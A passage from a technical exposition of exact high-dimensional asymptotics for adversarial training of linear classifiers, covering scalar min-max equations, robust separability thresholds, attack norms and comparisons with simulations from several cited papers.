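‖u‖/√n = min over τ > 0 of { τ/2 + ‖u‖²/(2nτ) },

and the minimum is at τ = ‖u‖/√n. In exchange for the extra scalar τ, the length of u turns into a sum of squares, and one can then maximize over each u_i separately. What remains for each example is the maximum over u of ut − ℓ*(u) − κu²/2, where t is the bracket that multiplies u_i above and κ is a positive number. This maximum is equal to

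e_ℓ(t; κ) = min over v of { (t − v)²/(2κ) + ℓ(v) },

the Moreau envelope of the loss. It is a smoothed version of ℓ, never larger than ℓ itself, and it approaches ℓ as κ shrinks to zero. For the hinge loss it is 0 when t ≥ 1, (1 − t)²/(2κ) when t is between 1 − κ and 1, and 1 − t − κ/2 below that, so a piece of parabola replaces the corner at t = 1.

It remains to let n and d grow. The number m z₀ᵢ + r gᵢ has the same distribution as bξ, with ξ a standard Gaussian number. By the law of large numbers, the average of the n envelopes tends to an expectation and ‖h‖/√d tends to 1, which leaves

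min over m and r ≥ 0, max over τ > 0 of { E e_ℓ(‖μ‖m − εb + bξ; κ) − rτ/(2√α) }, with κ = r/(τ√α).

The derivation has so far established this limit for each fixed choice of the scalars. To conclude that the minima converge too, one uses convexity again, since convex functions that converge at every point also converge uniformly on bounded sets. If the minimizing m and r are unique, the statement about minimizers shows that the component of the trained weights along μ and the length of the rest tend to these two numbers. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi arrive at the same three-scalar problem. (In one term of the version they print for ℓ2 a factor ‖μ‖ is missing; their general theorem has it.) The robust error at a test budget ε_test is then

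Φ( ε_test − ‖μ‖m/b ).

### What the scalars mean

Two of the scalars describe the weights: m is the part that points along the true signal, and r is the length of the noise in all other directions. We can interpret τ and κ using the coefficients c_i from the previous section, which are minus the slopes of the loss at the training examples, here taken after the adversary's change. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives τ² = E c², so τ is the root mean square of the coefficients. The argument t of the envelope behaves like the lowered signed score of an example left out of training, and the minimizing v behaves like the same example's score when it is included. Since v = t + κc, κ measures how much an example raises its own score by being in the training set, which is a form of overfitting.

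Setting the derivatives with respect to m and r to zero and dividing one equation by the other gives a simple relation:

m/r = √α ‖μ‖ · E c / √(E c²).

If all coefficients are equal, the last factor is 1 and the robust error is that of the averaging classifier. Otherwise the factor is smaller than 1, and the error is what averaging would give with the smaller sampling ratio

α_eff = α (E c)² / E c².

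Unequal coefficients therefore have the same effect as discarding data. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² changes the values of the scalars but not this relation, so α_eff measures how far any of these training methods falls short of averaging, the best linear rule for such data.

The hinge loss makes a good worked example because its coefficients are explicit: c is 0 when t ≥ 1, (1 − t)/κ on the parabola and 1 below it. For ‖μ‖ = 2, α = 4 and a training budget of 1, solving the three equations numerically gives:

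| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | weight along the direction of μ | 2.10 |
| r | length of the weights in all other directions | 0.95 |
| τ | root mean square of the coefficients | 0.51 |
| κ | rise in an example's own score per unit of its coefficient | 0.94 |
| m/b | overlap of the weights with the signal | 0.911 |
| α_eff | sampling ratio at which averaging does equally well | 1.21 |

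The predicted standard error is 3.4%. At a test budget of 1, the robust error is 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for averaging on the same data. About 65% of the training examples have a coefficient of zero and no direct influence on the weights, 21% have a coefficient of 1, and the remaining 14% are exactly at the corner of the hinge loss. The equations also predict a robust error of 10.9% on the training examples, about half the error on fresh inputs.

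This analysis assumes that the training problem has a minimizer. When some linear classifier gets every training example right even after the adversary's change, scaling up its weights drives the loss toward zero. With the hinge loss, many different classifiers make the loss exactly zero. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi showed that such a classifier exists, with probability tending to 1, whenever α is below a threshold. By their formula, for ‖μ‖ = 2 the threshold is about 2.1 at a budget of 1 and about 21 without an adversary, so the training problem in the example above has a minimizer. Below the threshold, they study the direction to which gradient descent converges, that of the shortest θ with y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_q ≥ 1 for every example. Lagrange multipliers also put this problem in the primary form, and the same steps lead to a different set of scalar equations. Taheri and colleagues avoid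 treating the two cases separately by adding a penalty on the squared length of θ, which keeps the weights bounded at every α.

### Other attack norms

An ℓ2 adversary is a convenient special case because the norm ‖θ‖ depends on the weights only through m and r. For any other attack norm, the dual norm ‖θ‖_q depends on how the weights are spread over the features, so rotating the coordinates changes it. In proofs for ordinary training, one can rotate the problem so that μ points along the first axis. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that this simplification doesn't work for p ≠ 2, because the direction of μ affects the answer.

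The remedy is to keep the dual norm as an extra scalar. Write the budget as ε = ε₀d^(1/2 − 1/q), the scaling found in the previous section, and let N be the limit of d^(1/2 − 1/q)‖θ‖_q. The adversary lowers every signed score by ε₀N. Everything up to the auxiliary problem goes through as before, but θ⊥ can no longer simply point against h, because that direction may have a large dual norm. Let ω(m, r, N) be the limit of the largest value that −hᵀθ⊥/√d can take when θ has component m along the signal, length r across it and a scaled dual norm of at most N. The scalar problem is then

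min over m, r and N, max over τ > 0 of { E e_ℓ(‖μ‖m − ε₀N + bξ; ω/(τ√α)) − ωτ/(2√α) }.

For an ℓ2 attack, ω = r and N = b, and the problem reduces to the earlier one. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use such a quantity, called spherical width, to find their separability threshold. It measures the size of the set of weight vectors that the constraints allow. A tighter limit on the dual norm shrinks this set, which makes the classifier less able to fit noise.

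Computing ω is itself a problem in d dimensions, but Lagrange multipliers for its constraints split it into d separate ones. The rescaled weight of feature j is the number v that minimizes

(x_j − v)²/2 + λ|v|^q,

where x_j is a combination of the random number h_j and the rescaled mean √d μ_j, and λ is a multiplier. The minimum is again a Moreau envelope, this time of the power |v|^q, up to scaling. By the law of large numbers only the distribution of the entries √d μ_j matters. This is how the theory distinguishes a signal spread evenly over the features from one concentrated in a few, as the ℓ∞ table for the averaging classifier did.

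For an ℓ∞ attack, q = 1, and the minimizing v is x_j moved toward zero by λ, or exactly zero if |x_j| is below λ. Training against this adversary therefore removes features with weak evidence, much as was needed in the example of Dan and colleagues. For an ℓ1 attack, q is infinite and |v|^q is undefined, so Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove a separate theorem. In this case the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and a limit on it caps all weights at a common level without shrinking the small ones. Many features can therefore share that maximum without increasing the norm.

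Given these scalars, the robust error for a scaled test budget ε₀′ is Φ((ε₀′N − ‖μ‖m)/b). Counting all multipliers, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi need eight scalars for a general attack norm, and Taheri and colleagues also need eight for ℓ∞.

### Correlated features

If the noise has covariance Σ, the matrix in the training problem is ZΣ^(1/2), and the theorem produces the lengths of Σ^(1/2)θ and its parts instead of those of θ. The adversary's effect still depends on ‖θ‖_q. This makes the analysis harder because the same weight vector must satisfy conditions in two geometries, one set by Σ and the other by the ℓ_q norm, and separating out its component along the signal in one does not separate it in the other.

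Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi assume for simplicity that μ is an eigenvector of Σ, with Σμ = a²μ. Noise along μ then remains independent of noise orthogonal to it, and the standard deviation of the score is √(a²m² + ‖Σ^(1/2)θ⊥‖²). The separate minimizations over features become one joint minimization, which is a Moreau envelope with the squared distance weighted by Σ. The theorem assumes that the value of this envelope converges. For ℓ2 attacks, they show that it does if the eigenvalues of Σ and the rescaled entries of μ each have a limiting distribution.

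Taheri and colleagues assume that the entries of the signal, the eigenvalues of Σ and the signal's components along the eigenvectors have a joint limiting distribution, rather than requiring μ to be an eigenvector. They also require all eigenvalues to stay between two fixed positive bounds as d grows. This restriction matters for images, where variation shared across pixels can make the largest eigenvalue grow with d. Their scalar problem has nine variables for ℓ2 attacks, one more than for ℓ∞.

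### Solving the equations

The scalar problem has no explicit solution for the usual losses, but a computer can solve it quickly. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi run gradient descent on the minimization variables and gradient ascent on the maximization variables, which works because their problem is convex in the former and concave in the latter. Taheri and colleagues set all derivatives to zero and rearrange the equations so that each gives a new value for one scalar in terms of the rest. They start from a guess and apply these equations repeatedly until the values stop changing.

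Each step requires expectations over one or two random numbers. For an ℓ2 attack, a numerical integration rule with 100 points needs 100 values of the envelope, however large n and d are. Each value is explicit for the hinge loss and requires a short one-dimensional search for the logistic loss. An ℓ∞ attack adds an expectation over a Gaussian number and an entry of √d μ, which takes 10,000 evaluations on a 100 × 100 grid. In training, each step of gradient descent uses every entry of the data matrix twice, once for the scores and once for the gradient. The matrix has 640,000 entries when α = 4 and d = 400, the dimension Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use in their simulations, and each point in their plots is an average over 100 trials. The scalar equations save more computation as the problem grows, but one has to solve them again for every new α, training budget or penalty.

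### Other routes to the same equations

Several older methods lead to the same kind of equations. Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm with a correction term in each step, chosen so that a recursion for a few scalars gives the error of its estimates exactly in the proportional limit. If the algorithm converges to the minimizer of the training problem, the fixed point of the recursion describes that minimizer. Bayati and Montanari proved a formula for the error of the LASSO this way. Random matrix theory works best when the weights are an explicit function of the data matrix, as in least squares. For other smooth losses, it can be combined with leave-one-out arguments like Mai and Liao's. The replica method, from the physics of disordered materials, computes the average of a logarithm by averaging the k-th power of its argument for whole numbers k and then letting k go to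 zero. That last step is not rigorous, but the method is fast, is often right, and applies to non-convex problems.

The CGMT gives rigorous results without requiring a smooth loss. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that earlier rigorous results for general losses in regression all assumed smoothness and strong convexity, and the hinge loss has neither.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

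The derivation assumes Gaussian data at four points. Gordon's comparison applies only to Gaussian matrices. The split along the signal requires perpendicular noise components to be independent. Absorbing the labels into Z requires noise that is symmetric and has the same covariance in both classes. Finally, the formula for robust error treats the score of a fresh input as Gaussian. This last assumption is the easiest to relax, because the score is a sum over many features and such sums are often close to Gaussian. There is no such simple argument for the comparison step. Taheri and colleagues call the Gaussian assumption crucial to their analysis, though their experiments suggest that the predictions hold for a wider family of distributions.

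Convexity permits the exchange of minimum and maximum used to prove the reverse inequality. Without convexity, Gordon's inequality still gives a lower bound on the training loss, but this bound does not determine the weights or their robust error. The proof also uses convexity to pass from fixed scalars to the minimum over all of them and to show that the minimizing m, r and N are unique. The loss must also be decreasing so that the worst perturbation has a closed form and the term with the dual norm is convex.

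The analysis uses the linearity of the score twice. Linearity gives the adversary's problem the explicit solution ε‖θ‖_q, and it makes the data matrix appear as uᵀZθ once the conjugate has taken the matrix out of the loss. A network with several trained layers has neither property, and its training problem is not convex. If only the last layer is trained, on top of fixed random ones, the score is still linear in the trained weights and ordinary training remains convex. But the perturbation passes through the nonlinear first layer, so the inner maximum has no closed form. Taheri and colleagues suggest replacing the loss in this case with its linear approximation in the perturbation. The equations would then describe training against an adversary weaker than the worst case, and the difference would depend on how nonlinear the network is within the perturbation budget.

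## Two Gaussian classes: predicted curves and simulations

The same methods first gave exact results for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, took Gaussian inputs with independent features and outputs y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + w, where θ₀ is an unknown vector and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An ℓ2 adversary with budget ε can move the prediction ⟨x, θ⟩ away from y by a further ε‖θ‖, so the worst squared error on an example is (|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)². Averaging over fresh examples, and writing s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖², gives the two mean squared errors, or risks:

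standard risk = s²,

robust risk = s² + 2√(2/π) εs‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖².

The standard risk is smallest at the true vector θ₀, but the robust risk also grows with the length of θ, so a shorter vector does better on it. More data does not remove this conflict. Every best compromise between the two risks is provably a shrunken copy cθ₀ of the true vector. For example, with ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 after normalization and ε = 0.5, the true vector has a standard risk of 1 and a robust risk of 2.05. Shrinking it to about c = 0.52 lowers the robust risk to its minimum of 1.76 and raises the standard risk to 1.23.

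Varying the training budget in adversarial training produces a curve, which Javanmard and colleagues computed from a min-max problem in five scalars. In simulations with 1,000 features, this curve moves toward the best possible curve as α goes from 4 to 16 to 64, and they proved that it converges to the best possible curve as α goes to infinity. When α is below 1, moderate adversarial training lowers the standard risk. With more data, at α = 10, it barely lowers the standard risk, which soon starts to rise with the budget.

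In classification, the length of θ doesn't affect the predicted class, so this conflict disappears. With independent features and an ℓ2 adversary, the standard error of a linear classifier determines its robust error, as it did for the averaging classifier. Adversarial training can still change the direction of the weights, in a way that depends on the attack norm.

### Robust separability

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi study the two Gaussian classes introduced above, with means ±μ and covariance Σ, and allow them unequal frequencies. Their simplest results, and all their simulations, have Σ equal to the identity. They call a training set robustly separable at budget ε if some θ satisfies

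y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_q > 0 for every i.

The allowed perturbations of each training input form a ball around it. The condition requires a hyperplane through the origin that separates the balls of one class from those of the other. Equivalently, after rescaling θ, all signed scores must exceed 1 for some θ with ‖θ‖_q ≤ 1/ε. The adversary thus acts as a limit on the norm of the weights, which tightens as the budget ε grows.

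The separability threshold from the previous section is sharp: when α is above it, the probability that the training set is robustly separable tends to 0 instead of 1. Its value is

α\* = max over a ≥ 0 and t of ω(a, t)² / E[(1 − ‖μ‖t + √(a² + t²) ξ)₊²],

where ξ is a standard Gaussian number and (·)₊ sets negative values to zero. (Their theorem prints a minimum, but its proof and their worked examples require a maximum.) Here t is the component of θ along μ, and a limits the length of the rest. The denominator is the mean squared amount by which signed scores fall short of 1 when the weights have not adapted to the noise in the training set. The numerator measures how much the weights can make up by adapting: ω(a, t) is the spherical width from the previous section, the closest fit to random noise that the constraints allow, including ‖θ‖_q ≤ 1/ε. A larger budget shrinks ω and therefore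 lowers the threshold.

For an ℓ2 attack, their formula simplifies to a maximum over the overlap ρ between θ and μ:

α\* = max over ρ of (1 − ρ²) / E[(ξ + ε − ρ‖μ‖)₊²].

With no signal and no adversary, this gives α\* = 2, the classical result that a linear rule can usually fit random labels if there are fewer than two examples per feature. A mean of length 1, as in the simulations, raises the threshold to 3.7. An adversary with ε = 0.5 then lowers it to 1.5, and one with ε = 1 lowers it to 0.72.

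For a fixed α, the data stop being separable once the budget ε exceeds a threshold. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and an ℓ2 attack, this threshold is 0.33 when α = 2, 0.77 when α = 1 and 1.29 when α = 0.5. For an ℓ∞ attack and a mean with Gaussian entries, the corresponding thresholds are 0.44, 1.11 and 2.07 in units of 1/√d. They are larger because an ℓ∞ ball of radius c/√d fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius c, so every θ that withstands the ℓ2 adversary also withstands the ℓ∞ one. The threshold of 2.07 agrees with Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's remark that at α = 0.5 the data remain separable throughout their ℓ∞ plots, which end at 2.

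### ℓ2 training and the standard error

Recall that in the separable regime gradient descent finds the direction of the shortest θ whose lowered signed scores are all at least 1. Let v be a direction of unit length and M(v) its margin, the lowest signed score it gives to any training example. The constraint requires a length of at least 1/(M(v) − ε‖v‖_q), so the shortest solution points in the direction that maximizes

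M(v) − ε‖v‖_q.

An ℓ2 attack of size ε reduces the margin of every direction v by the same amount, ε, because ‖v‖₂ = 1. The direction with the largest margin is therefore the same for every ε, so adversarial training does not change the classifier's predictions, and the standard error is constant in ε. This holds for any separable training set, Gaussian or not, and does not require a high-dimensional limit. The robust error still rises with ε, but only because the adversary at test time gets stronger.

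Once the budget is too large for the data to be separable, the solution is no longer a maximum-margin classifier. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that increasing the ℓ2 training budget beyond this point lowers the standard error at every α they tried. This happens because the effective sampling ratio α_eff, which is below α when the examples have unequal coefficients, rises toward α as the coefficients become more equal. A larger budget makes them more equal by shortening θ, which brings the signed scores closer together. The trained direction therefore approaches the one given by averaging, the best rule for such data.

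Eventually the weights vanish altogether. The slope of the training loss at θ = 0 shows when: zero is the minimizer as soon as ε reaches the ℓp norm of the averaging classifier's weights, which for p = 2 tends to √(‖μ‖² + 1/α). The curves in the paper stop there. For ‖μ‖ = 1 the theory gives:

| α | Separable up to ε = | Standard error up to there | Standard error just before the weights vanish | Weights vanish at ε = |
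|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 32.0% | 28.2% | 1.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 30.7% | 25.6% | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 29.8% | 24.0% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 28.2% | 20.7% | 1.22 |

The gain is real but of limited use, because averaging achieves the errors in the fourth column without an adversary or optimization. Moreover, most of the improvement at small α occurs at training budgets near or above ‖μ‖ = 1, where no classifier would do better than guessing against an equally strong adversary at test time.

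### ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training

For other norms, ‖v‖_q varies with the direction, so the attack budget affects which direction training selects. The dual norm of an ℓ∞ attack is ℓ1, which is small for vectors with a few large entries, so training against this attack pushes the weights toward sparsity. The dual norm of an ℓ1 attack is ℓ∞, which is small for vectors whose entries all have similar magnitude, so training against it pushes the weights toward equal magnitudes. The simulated mean vectors have independent Gaussian entries, which are neither sparse nor equal in magnitude, and both kinds of training raise the standard error in the separable regime.

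The scalar problem makes this precise for ℓ∞. Setting the derivative of the auxiliary problem with respect to a single weight to zero shows that the trained weights behave like

θ_j ∝ sign(x_j) · max(|x_j| − ε, 0), with x_j = μ_j + h_j/√(α_eff d),

where the h_j are independent standard Gaussian numbers. So x_j is the estimate of μ_j that averaging would give at the sampling ratio α_eff, and training moves it toward zero by exactly the budget.

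When the entries of μ are Gaussian, the best guess of μ_j is proportional to x_j itself, and any thresholding loses information. The overlap between θ and μ is then a product of two factors: the overlap of the estimates x_j with μ, which improves as α_eff rises, and the correlation between the estimates before and after thresholding, which falls as ε rises. Solving the equations for α = 2, ‖μ‖ = 1 and the hinge loss gives:

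| Training budget × √d | α_eff | Overlap before thresholding | Factor from thresholding | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.578 | 1 | 28.2% |
| 0.44 (separability ends) | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.988 | 28.5% |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.739 | 0.898 | 25.3% |
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.799 | 0.585 | 32.0% |

At budget 0 the hinge loss has many minimizers, and the row describes the maximum-margin one. While the data are separable, α_eff hardly changes and thresholding does slight harm. Once they are no longer separable, the coefficients become more equal, α_eff more than doubles, and the standard error falls. At a budget of 2 few features keep any weight, and the loss from thresholding is much larger than the gain. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi report the same pattern for ℓ∞, where standard accuracy falls, rises and falls again, with a last turning point that shifts with α. When data are scarcer, the first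 stage is longer and raises the standard error more. At α = 0.5 the error climbs from 32.0% to about 35% before separability ends.

Their ℓ1 curves have a similar shape. Here training caps the large weights instead of removing the small ones, and capping a Gaussian estimate also loses information.

The harm is therefore partly due to the mean vector used in the simulations. If μ had a few large entries and zeros elsewhere, thresholding would remove mostly noise, and ℓ∞ training would probably lower the standard error even while the data are separable. To predict whether adversarial training will reduce accuracy, a practitioner needs to know how the signal is spread over the features, as well as the attack norm and α.

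### The simulations

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi tested the predictions with d = 400 features and mean vectors whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so ‖μ‖ is close to 1. Each dot in their plots averages 100 trials. One set of plots varies the normalized budget from 0 to 2 at α = 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 2 (200 to 800 training examples). Another varies d/n up to 10 (40 training examples) at normalized budgets of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

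For ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, the budget is a multiple of ‖μ‖_p. For ℓ∞ attacks it is a multiple of 1/√d, because the largest entry of √d μ grows like √(log d) and has no finite limit. The simulations use gradient descent on the adversarial loss, except under ℓ1 attacks, where the gradient of the dual norm has only one nonzero entry and convergence is extremely slow. For ℓ1 they use a general convex solver. In the separable regime, logistic and exponential loss have the same limit because both lead to the same direction, but above the threshold each loss has its own curve.

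Judging from plots, they describe the agreement at this size as "a near perfect match". The standard accuracies for ℓ∞ run from 64% to 76% on the vertical axis, so a systematic gap of one percentage point would be easy to see. Chance variation is much smaller. For the averaging classifier with n = d = 400 and a fixed mean of length 1, a first-order calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between training sets, so less than 0.1 for an average over 100 sets. The theory is therefore probably accurate to within a point at 400 features. Single training runs would scatter more widely around the curve.

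For the two Gaussian classes, accuracy declines steadily as d/n increases, with or without an adversary. The error therefore has no peak like the one in the regression problem, where the standard risk peaks near one feature per example and falls again as more features are added, a pattern called double descent. Javanmard and colleagues showed that the regression peak remains under adversarial training and moves to larger d/n as the adversary's budget grows.

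The simulated data follow exactly the distribution that the theorems assume, so these experiments check the mathematics but not whether a formula for Gaussian classes applies to photographs. They show that the infinite limit is a good enough approximation at a size of 400.

### Training budget and test budget

In the plots, the adversary at test time has the same budget as the one in training. The theory does not require this, since the test budget enters only the final formula. For the hinge classifier above, with α = 2 and an ℓ∞ training budget of 1/√d, the solution gives an overlap of 0.664 and a scaled dual norm of 0.522 per unit length of θ. Its robust error at a test budget of c/√d is then

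Φ(0.522c − 0.664)

for every c. Solving the problem again for a different training budget changes both constants:

| Training budget × √d | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2% | 42.9% | 58.7% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 25.3% | 34.4% | 44.4% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 36.6% | 41.3% | 51.2% |

Here, training with a larger budget than the one expected at test time can give a better classifier. Against an adversary with c = 1, the classifier trained at 2 does better than the one trained at 1, and even without an adversary, training at 1 is better than training at 0. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show more generally that the training budget that minimizes robust error usually differs from the test budget and depends on both α and the attack norm. In their example with a normalized test budget of 0.3, the best training budget falls as α grows. An engineer could find the best budget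 by training and attacking many classifiers, but if the model fits the data, solving the scalar problem on a grid of budgets takes far less computation.

They also compared adversarial training with plain averaging, which is linear discriminant analysis with identity covariance. Against ℓ2 attacks, averaging has the lower robust error, mostly by a small amount. Against ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training has the lower error once the budget exceeds a value that depends on α. Against ℓ1 attacks scaled with ‖μ‖₁, the robust error of averaging tends to 100% as d grows, because its largest weight exceeds the typical one by a factor that grows like √(log d), and an ℓ1 adversary puts its whole budget on the feature with that weight. Adversarial training caps the largest weights and keeps the error below 100%. The factor grows slowly, however, and is only about 3 at 400 features.

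### The best possible trade-off

The curves describe one family of training methods, and a different method might do better on both errors. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that their analysis does not determine the best trade-off between standard and robust accuracy that any method can achieve at a fixed α, or whether some form of adversarial training achieves it for every strength of the adversary.

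For ℓ2 attacks on equally likely classes with independent features and a mean of unknown direction, averaging has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error of any linear classifier in the limit, so there is no trade-off between the two. For ℓ∞ attacks, the table above shows a trade-off, since the training budget that does best at c = 0 is not the one that does best at c = 2. The bounds of Dan and colleagues limit how much any other method could improve on a learned classifier's robust error, but they are rates for plentiful data and do not give the lowest achievable error at, say, α = 2.

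## Labels from a hidden linear rule: attack norms and regularization

In the two-class model the label comes first, and the input is a noisy copy of that class's mean. The second standard model reverses the order. All inputs come from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero and, in the simplest case, identity covariance. A hidden weight vector θ\* of length 1 then produces the labels:

y = sign( ⟨x, θ\*⟩ + τζ ),

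where ζ is an independent standard Gaussian number and τ sets the amount of label noise. With τ = 0, a classifier with θ = θ\* makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But there is no gap between the classes. The inputs are densest at the boundary, where the hidden score ⟨x, θ\*⟩ is close to zero, so even a small budget lets an adversary flip many answers.

### Robust error from two correlated Gaussians

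Divide the learned score by the length of the weights to get a standard Gaussian number U. Scale the noisy hidden score to variance 1 and call it V. The label is the sign of V, and the correlation between U and V is the overlap of θ with θ\*, divided by √(1 + τ²). Call this correlation ρ. An adversary with an ℓp budget ε succeeds when yU is at most

t = ε‖θ‖_q / ‖θ‖₂.

Given U = s > 0, V has mean ρs and variance 1 − ρ², so the classifier's answer is right with probability Φ(ρs/√(1 − ρ²)). Integrating over all inputs that the classifier gets right by a margin below t gives

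robust error = (1/π) arccos ρ + 2 ∫₀ᵗ φ(s) Φ( ρs/√(1 − ρ²) ) ds,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The first term is the standard error. The second, often called the boundary error, is the share of inputs that only the attack makes wrong. Taheri and colleagues and Vilucchio and colleagues both prove a version of this formula. Again only three numbers matter: the overlap, length and dual norm of the weights.

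A higher ρ lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error, because the adversary can only flip answers that were already right. (A remark in the paper by Vilucchio and colleagues has these two directions reversed.) For a fixed t, the sum of the two, which is the robust error, still falls from Φ(t) at ρ = 0 to 2Φ(t) − 1 at ρ = 1. Standard and robust error therefore conflict only if a change in the weights also changes t. Under an ℓ2 attack on uncorrelated features, t equals ε for every classifier, so standard and robust error again rank classifiers in the same order. Taheri and colleagues point out that the best training budget against such an attack is therefore the one that minimizes the length of the weights' component perpendicular to θ\* divided by their component along it. An engineer could find this budget by comparing standard errors on held-out data, without running any attack.

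The averaging classifier again makes a simple example. With τ = 0, the mean of yx is √(2/π) θ\*, and the noise in the average has squared length 1/α, so ρ = 1/√(1 + π/(2α)). Averaging is no longer the best rule for such data, but it gives explicit numbers for an ℓ2 attack:

| α | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.5 | Robust error, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.9% | 58.6% | 77.0% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
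| 4 | 17.8% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| unlimited | 0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |

At ε = 1, training on unlimited data eliminates the standard error but lowers the robust error by less than 9 points. The weights are then exactly θ\*, and every remaining error comes from a perturbation that also changes the true class.

By this measure, θ\* is less robust than a rule that answers +1 only when the hidden score exceeds ε. Under attack, this rule never errs on class −1 and errs on class +1 only when the hidden score is below 2ε. Its robust error is Φ(2ε) − 1/2, or 34.1% at ε = 0.5 and 47.7% at ε = 1. No classifier can do better, since two inputs of opposite class within 2ε of each other cannot both be classified correctly under attack. The theorems in this section cover only classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and none of these can reach this optimum.

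### Sampling ratio and training budget

Taheri and colleagues predict the three numbers for a trained classifier by repeating the min-max derivation, changing only the signed score of a fresh input. For two classes, this score was ‖μ‖m plus Gaussian noise. Here, when τ = 0, it is m|S| + rG, where S and G are independent standard Gaussians, m is the component of θ along θ\*, and r is the length of the rest of θ. The same scalar problem then gives the limits.

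For noiseless labels they trained with the hinge loss and no penalty, again on 200 features. Both errors fell as α grew, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. At a fixed α, adversarial training hardly improved the robust error. This is expected for ℓ2 attacks, because the formula puts the robust error of any such classifier with ρ ≥ 0 between 68.3% and 84.1% at ε = 1, and training can move it within that range only by improving ρ. Collecting more data is more promising here than adversarial training.

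They also conjectured that this model has a threshold for robust separability, like the one for two Gaussian classes. Without an adversary, noiseless labels are separable at every α, because θ\* separates them. Adapting the threshold formula of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi to this model gives a threshold of about 1.8 for a moderate ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so a perfect robust fit is already impossible with two examples per feature.

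For two Gaussian classes, Taheri and colleagues compared the trained classifiers with the best achievable robust error. With ‖μ‖ = 1, an ℓ2 attack, the exponential loss and no penalty, they proved that adversarial training reaches the optimum, Φ(ε − 1), as α goes to infinity, for any training budget below 1. The weights tend to (1 − ε_train)μ, so the training budget affects only their length. Under ℓ∞ attacks, their curves for the hinge loss also approach the optimum. The best training budget was usually larger than the test budget. It fell as α grew, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also found, so a budget tuned on a small data set may be too large once the data set grows. A larger training budget hardly changed standard error for very small α, reduced it for intermediate α and increased it for large α.

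### Stopping short of a perfect fit

When the data are robustly separable, gradient descent without a penalty ends at a classifier that fits every perturbed training example. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can raise the robust error even when the labels contain no noise. In training with the logistic loss against ℓ∞ perturbations and a penalty λ‖θ‖₂², letting λ go to zero gives the classifier with the largest robust margin, but a strictly positive λ gives a lower robust error.

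Their hidden rule uses a single feature, θ\* = (1, 0, …, 0), and the budget is ε = ε₀/√d. Let ν∥ be the limit of the weight on that feature, ν the limiting length of the whole weight vector, and D the limit of the ℓ1 norm of the other weights divided by √d. Their theorem gives the formula above with

ρ = ν∥/ν and t = ε₀D/ν,

and a scalar optimization problem supplies ν∥, ν and D for each λ, including the limit λ → 0. They measured robust error only under perturbations that preserve the true label, which here means that the adversary cannot touch the first feature. That removes one weight out of d from the ℓ1 norm, so in the limit it makes no difference.

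Donhauser and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that a penalty helps because it makes the weights sparser, lowering the ratio of their ℓ1 to their ℓ2 norm and therefore t. Under a strong penalty, ordinary training is close to averaging, and adversarial training maximizes the average signed score minus ε times the ℓ1 norm. Under a very weak penalty, adversarial training maximizes the minimum score instead. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising every score requires some weight along each input, which makes the weight vector dense.

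In the limit of a very strong penalty, the weights in the main experiment of Donhauser and colleagues (1,000 examples, 8,000 features, ε = 0.1) are proportional to the average of the signed inputs with every entry moved toward zero by ε. The useful feature has an average near 0.80. The averages of the useless features have a standard deviation of only 0.032, so this step sets about 99.8% of them to zero. If θ\* were spread evenly over all 8,000 features, each would have an average of about 0.009, and the same step would destroy the signal. Donhauser and colleagues chose a sparse rule because it suits ℓ∞ training, so their classification result describes a favourable case.

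In the simulations, once the classifier fitted all perturbed training examples, weakening the penalty much further raised both standard and robust error substantially. Stopping gradient descent early worked about as well as a penalty. Simulations at ε = 0.05, again with 1,000 examples, compared λ = 1 with λ → 0 and followed the curves predicted by the theorem, but the scalar problem became numerically unstable where d/n was small. Flipping some of the training labels also lowered the unpenalized classifier's robust error, because it made a perfect fit impossible, but a well-chosen penalty always gave a lower robust error.

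They proved a similar result for ridge regression trained without an adversary. The error in the weights consists of a shortfall along θ\* and unwanted weight in other directions. Both contribute equally to the standard risk, which without noise is lowest as λ → 0. An adversary who must preserve the true output can exploit only the unwanted weight, which the ridge penalty reduces faster than it increases the shortfall.

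The experiments on real data tested the phenomenon but not the formula. Small neural networks trained on a cleaned set of handwritten 1s and 3s from MNIST had higher robust accuracy when training stopped early than when it ran to convergence. In practice, this means choosing the penalty or stopping time by robust error on held-out data, even if the labels are clean and the training loss is still falling.

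### Features that differ in usefulness and exposure

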